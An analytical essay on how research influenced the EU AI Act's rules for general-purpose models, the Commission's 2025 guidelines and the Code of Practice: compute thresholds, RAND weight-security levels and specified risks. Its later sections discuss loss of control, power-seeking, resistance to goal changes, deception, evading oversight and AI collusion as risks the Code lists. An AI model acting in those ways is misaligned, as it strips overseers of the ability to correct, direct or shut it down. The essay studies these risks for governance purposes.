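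The presidency's draft of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), also set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, above which a model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The draft chapter cited no research. France, Germany and Italy did not support the presidency's approach, according to Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*. Negotiators discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26 and settled on 10^25 in the political agreement of 8 December. France still considered this threshold too low in early 2024.

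Neither of the presidency's two notes explains why the threshold was lowered from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. One effect was to cover GPT-4, which was already on the market. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, above the final threshold and well below the earlier one. Negotiators may have wanted this result, but Recital 111 of the Act says only that, according to the state of the art, compute is one of the relevant approximations for capabilities.

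### Where the wording came from

Each element of the Act discussed here has one of three labels. Its source is *documented* if legislators or negotiators pointed to it, at least in general terms, and *plausible* if an earlier publication closely resembles the Act but no official paper connects the two. Otherwise the element is *unexplained*.

The Act's definitions dropped the term "foundation model" but kept part of Stanford's definition of it. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a foundation model is trained on broad data, generally "using self-supervision at scale", and that developers can adapt it to many downstream tasks. In self-supervision, a model learns without human labels, for example by predicting the next word of a text. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model uses the same phrase and also refers to a wide range of tasks and to downstream systems.

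It is less certain that research influenced the documentation requirements. The November draft included a requirement for "datasheets" on training data and a footnote about adding a recital on "model cards". *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, introduced the first format, and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Mitchell and colleagues, introduced the second. Gebru had also co-written the facial analysis study that the Commission cited in its white paper. But the Commission's 2021 proposal already included datasheets for high-risk systems, and the negotiators could have copied the requirement from there without thinking of the research.

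Recital 110, which describes the systemic risks of general-purpose models, lists risks that "international approaches" have so far identified, but does not name these approaches. The list opens with intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The quoted phrase also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU issued at an AI safety summit in the United Kingdom on 1 November 2023.

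The rest of the list closely follows a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments had published two days before as part of their Hiroshima Process. Both texts warn that models may lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and may help attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities. Both mention models that copy themselves, with the word "self-replicating" in quotation marks, or train other models. Both end with the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", an odd phrase that two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have come up with independently.

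The dates are also consistent with this. In its October note, the presidency mentioned threats to life, public health and democracy, but not self-replication or alignment with human intent. The list was added between the draft of 28 November and the December agreement.

Much of the G7's list of risks resembles commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023. Some of the risks had already appeared in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a March 2023 report on the model's dangers, which covered weapons, cybersecurity and interactions with other systems. OpenAI had also let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether the model could replicate itself, and the model had failed. Research on dangerous capabilities and alignment thus probably reached the Act through company reports and then diplomacy, though the legislators documented only the diplomacy,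 in two words.

*Governing General Purpose AI*, a 2023 policy brief by Maham and Küspert for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, had described similar dangers, including models that fail to pursue human goals, help with biological weapons or assist cyber crime. The brief is a plausible influence on the general debate, but not on the Act's terminology. It used "systemic risks" for problems such as the concentration of economic power and disruption of the labour market, and it classed biological weapons under misuse, and accidents under unreliability. The AI Act puts weapons, loss of control and accidents all under systemic risk. Its use of the term is closer to that of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks. That law also served as a model for the two levels of duties in the AI Act's chapter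 on general-purpose models.

The duty to test models also draws on both research and EU law. Under Recital 114, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers of models with systemic risk should conduct and document "adversarial testing". For language models, this usually means red teaming, in which testers try to elicit harmful or otherwise unwanted behaviour, though the term recalls the adversarial examples in Article 15. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency wanted the AI Office to approve outside "red-testers". It took the idea of official approval from the Digital Services Act's "trusted flaggers", organisations that report illegal content and whose reports platforms must prioritise.

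Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model that has not reached the compute threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The November draft had a shorter version of this annex, which listed parameters or training data, the cost of training, and performance on benchmarks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, had related parameters and data to model performance. The final annex adds further criteria, including autonomy, access to tools, and the kinds of input and output. It gives biological sequences as its example of a special kind of input. President Biden's order had set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on such sequences.

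The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, a threshold that does not come from AI research. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law of 2022, uses 10,000 business users and 45 million end users to identify the largest platforms. The presidency's October note had both figures in square brackets.

| Element of the Act | Earlier use | Label |
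|---|---|---|
| "Self-supervision at scale" in the definition of a model | Stanford's definition of a foundation model, 2021 | Plausible source |
| Control and alignment with human intent (Recital 110) | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Documented, as an "international approach" |
| Self-replication; chemical, biological and cyber risks (Recital 110) | G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Documented, as an "international approach" |
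| Compute as a sign of capability (Article 51) | Unnamed "researchers"; possibly Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Documented in general, plausible for the paper |
| Threshold of 10^25 FLOP (Article 51) | Earlier proposals used 10^26 | Unexplained |
| Parameters and size of the data set (Annex XIII) | Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Plausible source |
| Biological sequences (Annex XIII) | US executive order, October 2023 | Plausible source |
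| 10,000 business users (Annex XIII) | Digital Markets Act, 2022 | Plausible source, but a legal one |

### How to estimate training compute

Engineers usually estimate the compute for training a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the network, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes during training.

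The factor 6 comes from the two passes that training makes through the network for each token. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, because the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a sum. The backward pass calculates how the error depends on each weight. It takes about four operations per parameter, because the computer needs one set of results to adjust the weights and another to carry the error back to the previous layer.

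Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63% of the threshold, so the Act does not presume that the model has high-impact capabilities. The model would cross the threshold at about 111 billion parameters with the same data, or at about 24 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters.

A provider can check the estimate against its hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they reach 6.3 × 10^24 operations after about 18 days. FLOP counts operations, whereas FLOP/s measures a computer's speed, much as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* confuses the two in a footnote, which would turn a limit on total training computation into a limit on the computer's speed.

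Kaplan and colleagues used the formula to study scaling. They trained language models of many sizes and found that a model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute increase. Their result is probably the best scientific reason to expect more capable models above a compute threshold. But regulators cannot predict from a lower loss which new abilities a model will have, let alone whether those abilities are dangerous.

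Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the result in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They compared Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, with their new model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Both needed roughly the same compute, between 5 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula, but Chinchilla performed better on most tests. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ in capabilities, depending on how their developers divide that compute between model size and training data.

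### Criticisms of the threshold

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold becomes less useful. In 2023 Meta's researchers reported that LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks. By the formula, LLaMA-13B took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10^23. A threshold between the two would have covered GPT-3 but not the stronger LLaMA-13B. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* accordingly expects a FLOP threshold to lose its usefulness over time. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) also consider it an open question how future-proof the law is.

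The legislators anticipated this problem and allowed the Commission to amend the threshold and to designate a smaller model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Under Article 52, a provider must also notify the Commission of a model below the threshold if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. But such a model is not presumed to have these capabilities, so in practice someone has to test it and interpret the results first.

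The Act has also been criticised for how it links capability to risk. Anderljung and colleagues proposed their compute threshold for models with "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", whereas the Act uses its threshold for "high-impact capabilities" and ties systemic risk to those. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls the Act's definitions tautological. It also notes that smaller predecessors already posed most of the risks in GPT-4's system card, so it is unclear which risks are specific to advanced models. A strict reading of the definitions could exclude discrimination from systemic risk, although Recital 110 mentions it.

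The threshold, however, only creates a presumption. A provider whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission but may argue that the model has no systemic risk, a right the October note had proposed from the beginning. The threshold therefore identifies which models need a closer look. It still has serious consequences, because the duties apply unless the Commission accepts the provider's arguments.

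The presidency's reservation that the evidence came only from language models is harder to answer. A model for designing proteins may need much less compute and still help someone build a biological weapon. Annex XIII lets the Commission consider biological sequences, but only for general-purpose models, because Chapter V covers no others. A highly capable specialised model therefore falls outside the chapter however dangerous it is, and changing the FLOP threshold would not bring it in.

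Compute has a practical advantage over the alternatives because a company can calculate it before training starts, whereas it can test capabilities only once the model exists. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes problems with their cost and with access to data. HELM, a Stanford project, scores language models on seven qualities, including accuracy, robustness and bias, but someone would still have to decide which scores amount to a systemic risk. In its note, the presidency expected that better methods would eventually correct the FLOP threshold. Given what researchers could measure in 2023, a rebuttable presumption was a reasonable solution, although this does not justify the particular threshold.

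### The Commission's guidelines

On 18 July 2025 the European Commission approved its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It acknowledged input from a public consultation, the JRC's pool of experts and "other experts", none of whom it named.

The guidelines introduce a second compute threshold. As a rule, the Commission considers a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission called compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but preferred it because it combines model size and data in a single number, which is typically proportional to their product. This is the formula from the scaling research put into words, though the guidelines omit the factor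 of 6 and give no reference for it.

None of the four footnotes to the explanation of this criterion cites a technical work. Two clarify that text includes code and that audio includes speech, and a third leaves open whether the Commission will use benchmarks in future. The fourth explains why the threshold rose after the spring consultation. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, reports that the consultation's working paper had proposed 10^22 FLOP. The Commission had looked at examples of models with about a billion parameters, the size that Recital 98 associates with generality. Several had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but the Commission excluded these as unrepresentative because universities or non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

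Under the formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after 1.7 trillion training tokens and 10^23 after 17 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply that a model of this size makes the best use of compute when trained on about 20 billion tokens. Companies train small models for much longer because they are cheap to run, so the Commission's number may well describe commercial practice, but the number depends on which models the Commission counted as typical in 2025.

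The Commission also made a scientific claim to justify the types of output it had chosen. It wrote that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output confers such a wide range of capabilities. Many researchers would agree, but the Commission cited no research to support the claim.

In one of the Commission's examples, a model that only transcribes speech and was trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion, although it is not general-purpose. In another, a chess program trained with the same compute does not meet it, because it generates neither language nor images. The Commission therefore allows exceptions for models above the compute threshold that are too narrow to count as general-purpose, and for models below it that are versatile enough to count.

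Providers can estimate compute from their hardware or from the model's architecture, and the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used 10.4 × 10^24, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. The total includes initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. It excludes the computation that a finished model uses to answer questions, although using more computation at that stage often improves the answers. The JRC's study on compute covers these measurement questions in more detail.

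In February 2025 the Commission had issued two other sets of guidelines, on the definition of an AI system and on prohibited practices. The definition closely follows the one the OECD revised in November 2023. The OECD was thus an intermediary source, as it had been for the impact assessment.

The Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In Recital 44 the legislators express serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems and name three shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues had used the same three terms in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on whether facial movements reveal emotions. They found that people do not reliably express the same emotion with the same movements, that one movement can express different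 emotions, and that studies had paid too little attention to culture and context.

The Parliament's 2023 version of the recital explained each term in brackets, in wording close to the review's. The legislators later removed the explanations and kept the terms. No reference connects the two texts, so the review is only a plausible source, though the drafters seem unlikely to have arrived at the same three shortcomings independently. In this psychology review, Barrett and colleagues questioned whether the systems measure anything real, a problem that better engineering alone could not fix.

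Drafters of implementing acts have less occasion to use research, because technical studies have little to offer on questions of procedure and competence. The Commission's implementing regulation of March 2025 on the scientific panel, for example, sets out how the Commission selects the experts and how they can issue alerts. The 2026 amendments to the Act also addressed a question of competence by clarifying when the AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The panel may eventually matter more than the regulation that created it, since its members can bring new findings directly to the Commission.

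## The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Commission's guidelines help a company determine whether its model falls under Chapter V, and the Code of Practice describes how the company can then comply. The Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. Nine chairs and vice-chairs wrote it, in three working groups on risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance. Several had published research on these subjects, but they named only one research report in the final text.

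In a chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle that a company completes before putting a model on the market. The company identifies the systemic risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits it has set in its own Safety and Security Framework. If a risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models.

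### Three drafts and a final chapter

The drafters published the first version of the Code in November 2024 and the final text on 10 July 2025, according to a guide by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The European Commission released the second draft on 19 December 2024, and the third followed on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Participants sent 354 comments on the first draft and 336 on the second.

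The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. In a survey on this draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office asked which criteria make a risk systemic and which performance indicators the Code should contain.

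In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the drafters responded to both questions by explaining how they had chosen the risks and adding dozens of indicators, many with numerical targets. For the most serious risks, for example, companies were to reproduce half of their evaluations. They were also to spend 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's abilities as on their largest non-safety project. The drafters gave no source for these figures and called them preliminary. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they removed all the indicators and told readers not to expect them back.

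The drafters also shortened the text. The second draft had 19 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, the third had 16, and the final chapter has 10. They reduced the specified risks to four by merging automated AI research into loss of control and moving discrimination to a list of further risks to consider.

Another change reduced the role of researchers. Under the December draft, an evaluation method was state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as one of the best indicators of what a model can do. Companies would also have had to get their key results for the most severe risks reviewed as thoroughly as a submission to a major machine-learning conference. The final definition refers only to the forefront of "relevant research, governance, and technology". The earlier wording would have given AI safety researchers a say in what counts as compliance,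 although nobody had explained who belongs to that group or how to find out what most of them think.

### The works that the drafters named

The second draft contains the most references. The drafters wrote that they had considered whether "major international frameworks and guidance" recognise a risk, and gave four examples: the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an interim report by a United Nations advisory body, and an OECD paper on future risks and benefits of AI. The UN body had already published its final report in September 2024.

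They named other works in the commitments on governance and security, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines model, which separates the people who run a business from those who monitor its risks and those who audit both. For security, they referred to RAND's security levels and a series of technical standards, mostly from NIST, the US standards agency.

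| Work | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft's list of commitments, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* | Named, with levels 3 and 4 | Named, with level 3 as a minimum | Named, as an example of guidance |
| International Scientific Report (interim) | Named | Not named | Not named |
| G7 code of conduct | Named | Not named | Not named |
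| UN and OECD reports | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Three Lines model | Named | Not named | Not named |
| NIST standards, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 | Named | Not named | Not named |

An absence from the middle column means little, because the commitments are a summary and the detailed measures were in separate documents. Comparing December with July shows that the drafters removed nearly all the references but kept much of the content those references had supported. Companies must still divide responsibility for risk between those who own it, those who monitor it and those who provide assurance, though the auditors' model is no longer cited. They must also still disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence their decisions to release a model, a requirement for which the drafters had cited the Seoul commitments.

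Governments commissioned the International Scientific Report after the 2023 Bletchley summit to summarise research on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio chaired both the report and the Code's group on technical safeguards. Daniel Privitera, his vice-chair in that group, was the report's lead writer, and Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency and copyright, contributed to it. Only the interim version existed in December 2024. The full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, six months before the final Code, but the drafters named neither version in the final Code.

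The Code's drafters clearly knew the report, since they had cited the interim report to explain how they selected the risks. In the final chapter, they shortened this explanation to a reference to "international approaches", the same vague phrase as in Recital 110 of the Act. A missing citation in the Code is therefore no evidence that the drafters were unfamiliar with a work. Citing the report could also have confused companies, because it uses "systemic risks" in a different sense from the Act, as does Maham and Küspert's 2023 brief.

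### RAND's security levels

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described 38 ways of attacking weights and defined five security levels. Each level is set by the strongest attacker that a developer's defences would probably stop.

| Level | Type of attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
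|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state institution, in a routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state institution, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

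Commenters on the first draft wanted more concrete rules, so the drafters introduced a specific security level in the second draft, in December. Companies committed to security in line with SL3, and the drafters encouraged those who expected attacks by states to aim for SL4 or above. The third draft made the requirement firmer, with companies having to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and to achieve higher goals as the measures specified.

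The final chapter no longer mentions the levels. Each company sets its own security goal and explains in the Model Report how far its measures agree with international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". On a first reading, this makes RAND's minimum optional.

However, the goal must cover certain attackers, "including non-state external threats" and insider threats. The glossary defines non-state external threats as equivalent to about ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This is RAND's description of the attacker at SL3, except that RAND gives the budget in dollars. The glossary also states that "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires, so Samwald and colleagues removed the SL3 label but kept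 its substance as a minimum.

The wording is too specific to be a coincidence, and the drafters had cited the report in two earlier drafts. This is the best-documented use of research in the Code, though the definition itself has no reference. A company could easily miss how much the security commitment requires if it reads only the commitment itself.

The Code also requires versions of five safeguards that Nevo and colleagues recommended in their RAND report: keeping weights on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access, guarding against insiders, hiring outside experts to attempt break-ins, and protecting the weights during use. Most of these are common security practice and could have come from the NIST standards in the second draft.

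Limiting how fast data can leave a system is particularly useful for protecting model weights because the files are large. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, its weights fill a terabyte. A thief who can send out one gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes to copy them, but at one megabyte per second the theft takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team much more time to notice.

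METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models and grew out of the Alignment Research Center, wrote sample frameworks for companies based on the Code. The version based on the third draft repeated the SL3 minimum.

### What the drafters had published

Authors shared with the research literature are easier to find in the Code than in any other document around the Act. The strongest link is the unusual phrase "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which appears in the abstract of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues. Bengio chaired the Code's working group responsible for technical safeguards. The drafters used the phrase in the second draft, in a list of possible safeguards, and kept it in the final chapter. They wrote that they had added the list after commenters asked for more detail. Neither text cites the other, but the shared wording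 is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed to prove that an AI system is safe instead of only testing it. Their approach uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a calculated probability. The proof is only as reliable as the world model, and nobody has an accurate model of what millions of people do with a chatbot. In 2020 the JRC's scientists found that even proofs about the effects of small changes to an image did not scale to large networks. The Code lists safety guarantees of this kind as an option, so a company can comply without them.

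Another safeguard probably came from two vice-chairs. The December 2024 list had six items and did not mention AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In January 2025, Chan and colleagues, including the vice-chairs Nitarshan Rajkumar and Markus Anderljung, published *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They proposed identifiers for agents, protocols for communication between agents, and systems for reporting incidents. The final chapter has a new item on "safe ecosystems of AI agents", with model identification, communication protocols and incident monitoring as its examples. The sequence of drafts, the paper's date and the shared authors suggest that the item came from the paper, but this evidence is circumstantial.

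Anderljung and Bengio had also contributed to *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Shevlane and colleagues. Eight of the nine dangerous capabilities it lists have a close counterpart in the Code: cyber offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, weapons acquisition, long-term planning, AI development, awareness of its own situation, and self-replication. The ninth, political strategy, has no separate entry. The paper also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, and recommends testing both. The Code likewise lists capabilities and "propensities" separately.

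Matthias Samwald, who chaired the group on risk assessment, co-wrote *Mapping Global Dynamics of Benchmark Creation and Saturation in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which collected data on 3,765 AI benchmarks and found that many soon became saturated, meaning that scores approached the maximum. The second draft gave saturated benchmarks as an example of methods that are not state of the art. Samwald's authorship makes it plausible that the paper influenced the draft but does not establish it, because saturation was already a common complaint among researchers.

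Other research by the drafters had little visible effect on the Code. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair in Samwald's group, had written with Dasha Pruss about evidence of racial bias in a predictive policing tool, but discrimination was dropped from that group's list of specified risks. Anderljung's 2023 paper on frontier regulation, from which the Act may have taken its compute threshold, considered licences for developing or releasing advanced models. The Code requires no licence, and the drafters could hardly have introduced one because the Act does not provide for it. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the governance group, is a former member of the European Parliament and had mainly written about the political power of technology companies. Alexander Zacherl had worked at DeepMind, and his contribution is hard to trace through publications.

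### The four specified risks

Companies that follow the chapter must assess four risks. The drafters cited the G7 code and the interim scientific report to support the overall selection of risks, not each definition.

The entry on CBRN risks refers to lower barriers to entry for people who want to design, acquire or use such weapons. The drafters stayed close to the G7 wording that Recital 110 also follows. The underlying research is on evaluating dangerous capabilities.

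"Cyber offence" is the title of a section in the interim scientific report. The Code's definition is again close to the G7's. In December the drafters mentioned vulnerability discovery, exploit generation and attack scaling, and in the final chapter they brought the definition closer still by adding "operational use", which is also in the G7 code and in Recital 110.

"Loss of control" is another heading in the interim report. The drafters used it in the first draft, changed it to "loss of human oversight" in the second and then returned to it. They define it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The definition resembles *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares and colleagues, an alignment paper on designing systems that let their developers correct them or switch them off. The link is only an inference, since the idea had been common in alignment research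 for a decade.

Harmful manipulation has the least certain origin. The drafters described election interference and large campaigns in the second draft, then added personalised targeting and "multi-turn interactions" (conversations in which the model can respond to what a person says) in the final version. Experiments on persuasion had tested this combination. Salvi and colleagues, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), had 820 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 82% higher than in debates between people. If 30% of participants had moved towards a human opponent's position, about 44% would have moved towards GPT-4's.

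The drafters may have had this experiment in mind, but they cited no research on persuasion. They also had a legal model in the Act, which prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The Code defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs".

| Specified risk | Research tradition | Closest earlier publication | Link |
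|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Dangerous-capability evaluation | G7 code of conduct, 2023 | Cited in the second draft |
| Loss of control | Alignment research | Interim scientific report, 2024 | Cited in the second draft |
| Cyber offence | Dangerous-capability evaluation and security | G7 code and interim scientific report | Cited in the second draft |
| Harmful manipulation | Experiments on persuasion | Salvi and colleagues, 2024 | Inferred |

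The four risks also match those tracked in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the company's December 2023 rules for testing and releasing advanced models: CBRN threats, cybersecurity, persuasion and "model autonomy". The Code's drafters did not name the framework, and they could have arrived at a similar list from the G7 code. The lists no longer matched by July 2025, because OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in April. Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework two months after the Code appeared, so the Code may also have influenced the companies.

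### Tendencies of models

The final chapter lists ten propensities after the capabilities and gives no reference for any of them. The first two are misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values, which the second draft combined. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) explains why they differ. A system that does exactly what its user intends can still cause harm if that intent is harmful.

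The tendency to "hallucinate", or state false things as facts, is studied in research on language generation, which Ji and colleagues reviewed in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2023). Discriminatory bias is a subject of fairness research. The drafters of the second draft were concerned that a model could pass on discriminatory patterns to many systems built on it, as Bommasani and colleagues had argued in their 2021 report on foundation models. Lack of reliability is a standard subject of robustness research, such as Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests of how image classifiers handle snow and fog.

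"Lawlessness" is a more unusual entry, defined as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar situation would have. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who co-wrote the 2023 paper on frontier regulation with Anderljung, had argued in a series of essays from 2022 that developers should design "law-following AI". Laws apply to people and companies, so strictly speaking a model cannot break one. The drafters' definition solves this problem by referring to the duties a person would have.

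Alignment researchers have discussed power-seeking and resistance to goal changes since at least Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect their goals, because both help with almost any purpose. Separate research examines whether models deceive people or evade oversight, and how evaluators can detect this.

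The last two entries, "colluding" and "mis-coordination or conflict", are about how multiple AI systems interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, uses the same three categories. In that report, miscoordination occurs when systems with the same aim fail to work together, and conflict occurs when their aims differ. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, for example when pricing programs keep prices high.

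The match is nearly perfect, but Hammond and colleagues published their report in February 2025, before the final Code but two months after the categories had appeared in its second draft. Anka Reuel, a vice-chair of the governance group, co-wrote the report and may have known the classification before publication. The Code and the report may also share a source, since all three ideas are much older in game theory.

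| Propensity | Research tradition | Closest publication | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with intent or values | Alignment research | Gabriel, 2020 | Inferred |
| Harmful use of capabilities | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Inferred; shared authors |
| Hallucination | Language generation | Ji and colleagues, 2023 | Inferred |
| Discriminatory bias | Fairness | Bommasani and colleagues, 2021 | Inferred; Bommasani was a vice-chair for transparency and copyright |
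| Lack of reliability | Robustness | Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019 | Inferred |
| Lawlessness | Law and alignment | O'Keefe, 2022 | Inferred |
| Resistance to goal changes, power-seeking | Alignment research | Omohundro, 2008 | Inferred |
| Collusion, miscoordination and conflict | Multi-agent research | Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | Inferred; shared author, but published after the draft |

### How companies have to test their models

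The chapter's rules on evaluation use researchers' methods and vocabulary throughout, again without references, so all the links in this part are inferred.

One method on the list is the human uplift study. Researchers give two groups of people the same task but let only one group use the model. The difference between their results is the uplift. OpenAI published such a study in January 2024, with 50 biology experts and 50 students who answered questions about creating a biological threat. Half of the experts and half of the students could use only the internet, and the rest could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

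This uncertainty illustrates why Samwald and colleagues ask for sufficiently large samples and measures of statistical significance. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, from Anthropic, recommends calculating standard errors for language model evaluations. It appeared in November 2024, one month before the drafters explained in detail what they meant by scientific rigour. A model that solves half of 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so its true success rate could plausibly lie between about 40% and 60%. That range may straddle a company's limit. With 400 tasks, it narrows to between about 45% and 55%.

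The chapter divides rigour into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is correct for the test itself, and externally valid if it also holds outside the test. Donald Campbell introduced these two terms in psychology in the 1950s, and *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao et al., 2021) applied them to machine learning. *BetterBench* (Reuel et al., 2024), which is close to the chapter in subject and date, checked 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most did not report statistical significance or make results easy to replicate.

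Under the glossary, companies should respect "canary strings", a tool from machine learning. These are unique sequences of characters that researchers place in files with test questions. A developer can search its training data for the sequence and remove the files that contain it, so that the model doesn't learn the answers in advance. The large benchmark collection BIG-bench (2022) made the practice widely known.

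Companies also have to use "model elicitation", which means bringing out a model's full abilities before measuring them. A model may fail a task when simply asked a question but succeed when given tools, better instructions or more time. Davidson and colleagues surveyed such improvements in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023) and found that most raised benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. This is a further weakness of the Act's compute threshold, because a model can become more capable with little additional training compute. The Code's second draft used their term for these techniques, "post-training enhancements".

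The chapter requires companies to match the efforts of people who might misuse a model. This standard is sensible but hard to verify, because nobody knows exactly what future attackers will try. The drafters therefore also ask for a safety margin in case an evaluation has underestimated the model.

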